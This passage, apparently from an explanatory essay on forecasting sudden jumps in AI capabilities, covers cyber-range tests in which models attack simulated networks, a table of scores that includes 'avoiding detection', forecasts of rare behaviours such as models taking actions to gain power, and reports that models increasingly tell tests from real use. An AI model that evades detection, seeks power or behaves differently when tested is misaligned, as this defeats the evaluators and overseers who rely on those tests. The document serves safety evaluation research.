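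AISI also fits a trend to the separate challenges, based on how long they take human experts. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, the first pace multiplies the length by 2.8 and the second by 5.9. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI warns that this evidence doesn't show when AI will reach a particular threshold. It has also nearly run out of hard enough tasks. The suite has only six that take eight hours or more, and the newest models solve almost all of them.

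The sharpest jump came on a harder exercise. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a simulated network with stronger protection and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, but both Astra models solved it in every completed run. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". The forecast was informal, but it came from people who had followed these abilities since 2023.

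These results don't show that the models could do the same to a real company. AISI had disabled their safeguards. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that nobody was responding to the attack and that a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI had intended. The headline result also counts only complete solutions, so it doesn't show how close GPT-5.6 Sol came to one. A score for partial progress might have made the jump look smaller.

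### When the parts look better than the whole

Irregular tested the same generation of models on single skills and on multi-stage scenarios. The table also shows what the product rule would predict if every scenario used each skill once.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
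| Product of the three | 41% | 52% |
| Multi-stage scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The product rises by about a quarter, but success on the scenarios more than doubles, even though the weakest skill hardly improves. That skill therefore can't have been what held GPT-5.6 Sol back. The scenarios may require a lower level of that skill than the separate tests do. They also require the model to plan and recover from failures, which the single-skill tests may not measure.

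The 100% scores on two skills also hide any further improvement, because a model that barely solves every task in a test scores the same as one that could solve much harder tasks. Multi-stage scenarios may use a skill many times, so even a small remaining error rate can matter. The comparison is rough, since Irregular used only 22 single-skill tasks and 10 scenarios, but a forecast based on these single-skill scores would have missed most of the gain.

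Scores on separate tasks can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI compared *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, with the best closed ones. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier, on 70 separate tasks. But on the full attack, The Last Ones, AISI found that it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the separate tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the full attack. These open-weight models had apparently caught up on separate tasks sooner than on combining them.

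### Rare behaviour in an existing model

Developers also have to anticipate behaviors too rare for a normal test to catch. A test might use a thousand queries, whereas a popular model receives billions. In the 2025 paper *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Erik Jones and colleagues showed how to estimate which behaviors will appear over the larger number of queries.

"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" estimates the probability $p$ that a model responds to each test query with the unwanted behaviour, even when $p is far too small for the behaviour to appear in a few attempts. The method converts each $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and uses only the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the statistics of extremes such as record floods, suggests that the highest score should rise by a constant amount each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

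Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. Extending the trend gives about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 queries, 1.7% for the worst of 100,000 and 6.5% for the worst of a million. Jones and colleagues made useful forecasts of this kind for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. The behaviours they forecast included helping with dangerous chemistry and taking actions to gain power.

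This resembles forecasting a capability jump because the ordinary score is zero in both cases. But Jones and colleagues keep the model fixed and increase the number of queries, so their test already contains mild versions of the event they want to predict. Forecasting a capability jump requires predicting how a different model will behave. PassUntil comes closer to that because it tracks small success rates from one model to the next. A developer could use the method of Jones and colleagues to predict that users will occasionally get dangerous help from the current model, but not to predict what its successor will do.

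### Watching components or testing the whole

Some researchers want developers to track component skills as an early warning. Howe's proposed library of runs that can't acquire a capability and the shared tests that Lubana and colleagues suggest would both serve this purpose. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under the direction of human researchers, makes broader recommendations. It recommends that governments follow several leading indicators in real time, using systems that can detect breaks in a trend as well as extend it. It also recommends that governments agree in advance which observations would make them reconsider their plans.

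The strongest reason for an early warning is that some safeguards must be in place before a model has the capability. OpenAI's Critical level applies during development, so a test of the finished model comes too late. When OpenAI realised that Astra might have reached that level, it had to pause any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the stricter security requirements. With several months' notice, it could have prepared the required security, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy gave no such notice.

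Sceptics reply that nobody knows which skills belong on the list. Anthropic has admitted that it can't say in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. This supports the sceptics, since identifying every part of a capability is harder than recognising the whole. The component tests in Irregular's results had another weakness, because scores on them reached 100% while models were still far from solving the scenarios.

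They also object that responding to false alarms takes a lot of time and money, and Howe's experiments show that a single precursor can produce many false alarms. OpenAI's response to its security problems in 2026 gives an idea of how much. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models and a longer delay to its largest planned run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored. These measures followed a real incident and a real change in capability, but a developer that responded this way to every false alarm would soon start ignoring warnings.

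If dangerous jumps are rare, even a fairly good warning sign would often be a false alarm. Suppose that 5 of 100 new models bring a particular jump, and that the sign precedes all 5 but also appears in 19 of the other 95 models. Only 5 of the 24 warnings, or 21%, would be right.

The alternative is to test whole tasks often and with strong *elicitation*, giving the model the tools, computing budget and fine-tuning it needs to do its best. Evaluators don't need a list of skills, and the results reflect the difficulty of combining them. Such testing can also be affordable. Zorz reports that a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so 50 runs would cost about $8,400, although each took around 15 hours.

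Direct tests also have weaknesses. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that it's hard to prove a model can't do something, because results depend on the prompt and the examples. In AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview, performance was still improving when the budget ran out at 100 million tokens, so a failure may mean only that the evaluator stopped too soon. A developer's next model may also go from no successes to success in every run, as happened on Zero Energy, however often the developer tests its current one.

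How much false alarms matter depends on what the warning triggers. A warning that is right one time in five is probably not reliable enough to justify a pause in training, but it is reliable enough to justify a week of more intensive testing, given the harm a missed capability could cause. Component tests are useful for deciding which whole tasks to test and how soon. The evidence from cyber exercises gives little reason to rely on them for more than that. In particular, a developer shouldn't relax because one skill on its list still looks weak, since success on multi-stage attacks can double without any improvement in the weakest measured skill.

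### Keeping a component out of the training data

If a harmful ability needs all its components, a developer could try to prevent it by withholding one. Okawa and colleagues suggest keeping the number of examples of that component below a critical threshold instead of removing them all, which they consider expensive and arguably impossible in a large dataset. In their image experiment, the model needed more examples to use a concept in new combinations than to reproduce the kinds of picture it had seen.

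Applying a small model's threshold to a large model would be risky. In Zhao and colleagues' MMLU experiment, the larger model reliably learned the exam format from a smaller share of exam questions than the smaller model needed. If harmful skills behave the same way, an amount of text too small to teach them to today's model may be enough to teach them to its successor.

The evidence for removing as much as possible is better. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models lacked the targeted knowledge and showed no loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted relearning it when fine-tuned on up to 300 million tokens of such text. Existing safeguards added after training failed with less than a tenth as much fine-tuning.

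The filtered models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so a search tool could raise the factor in the product that filtering had lowered. Components with many legitimate uses are also harder to filter out. A developer can remove specialised texts about pathogens without much loss, but a model that had never learned to read code or to plan would be of little use.
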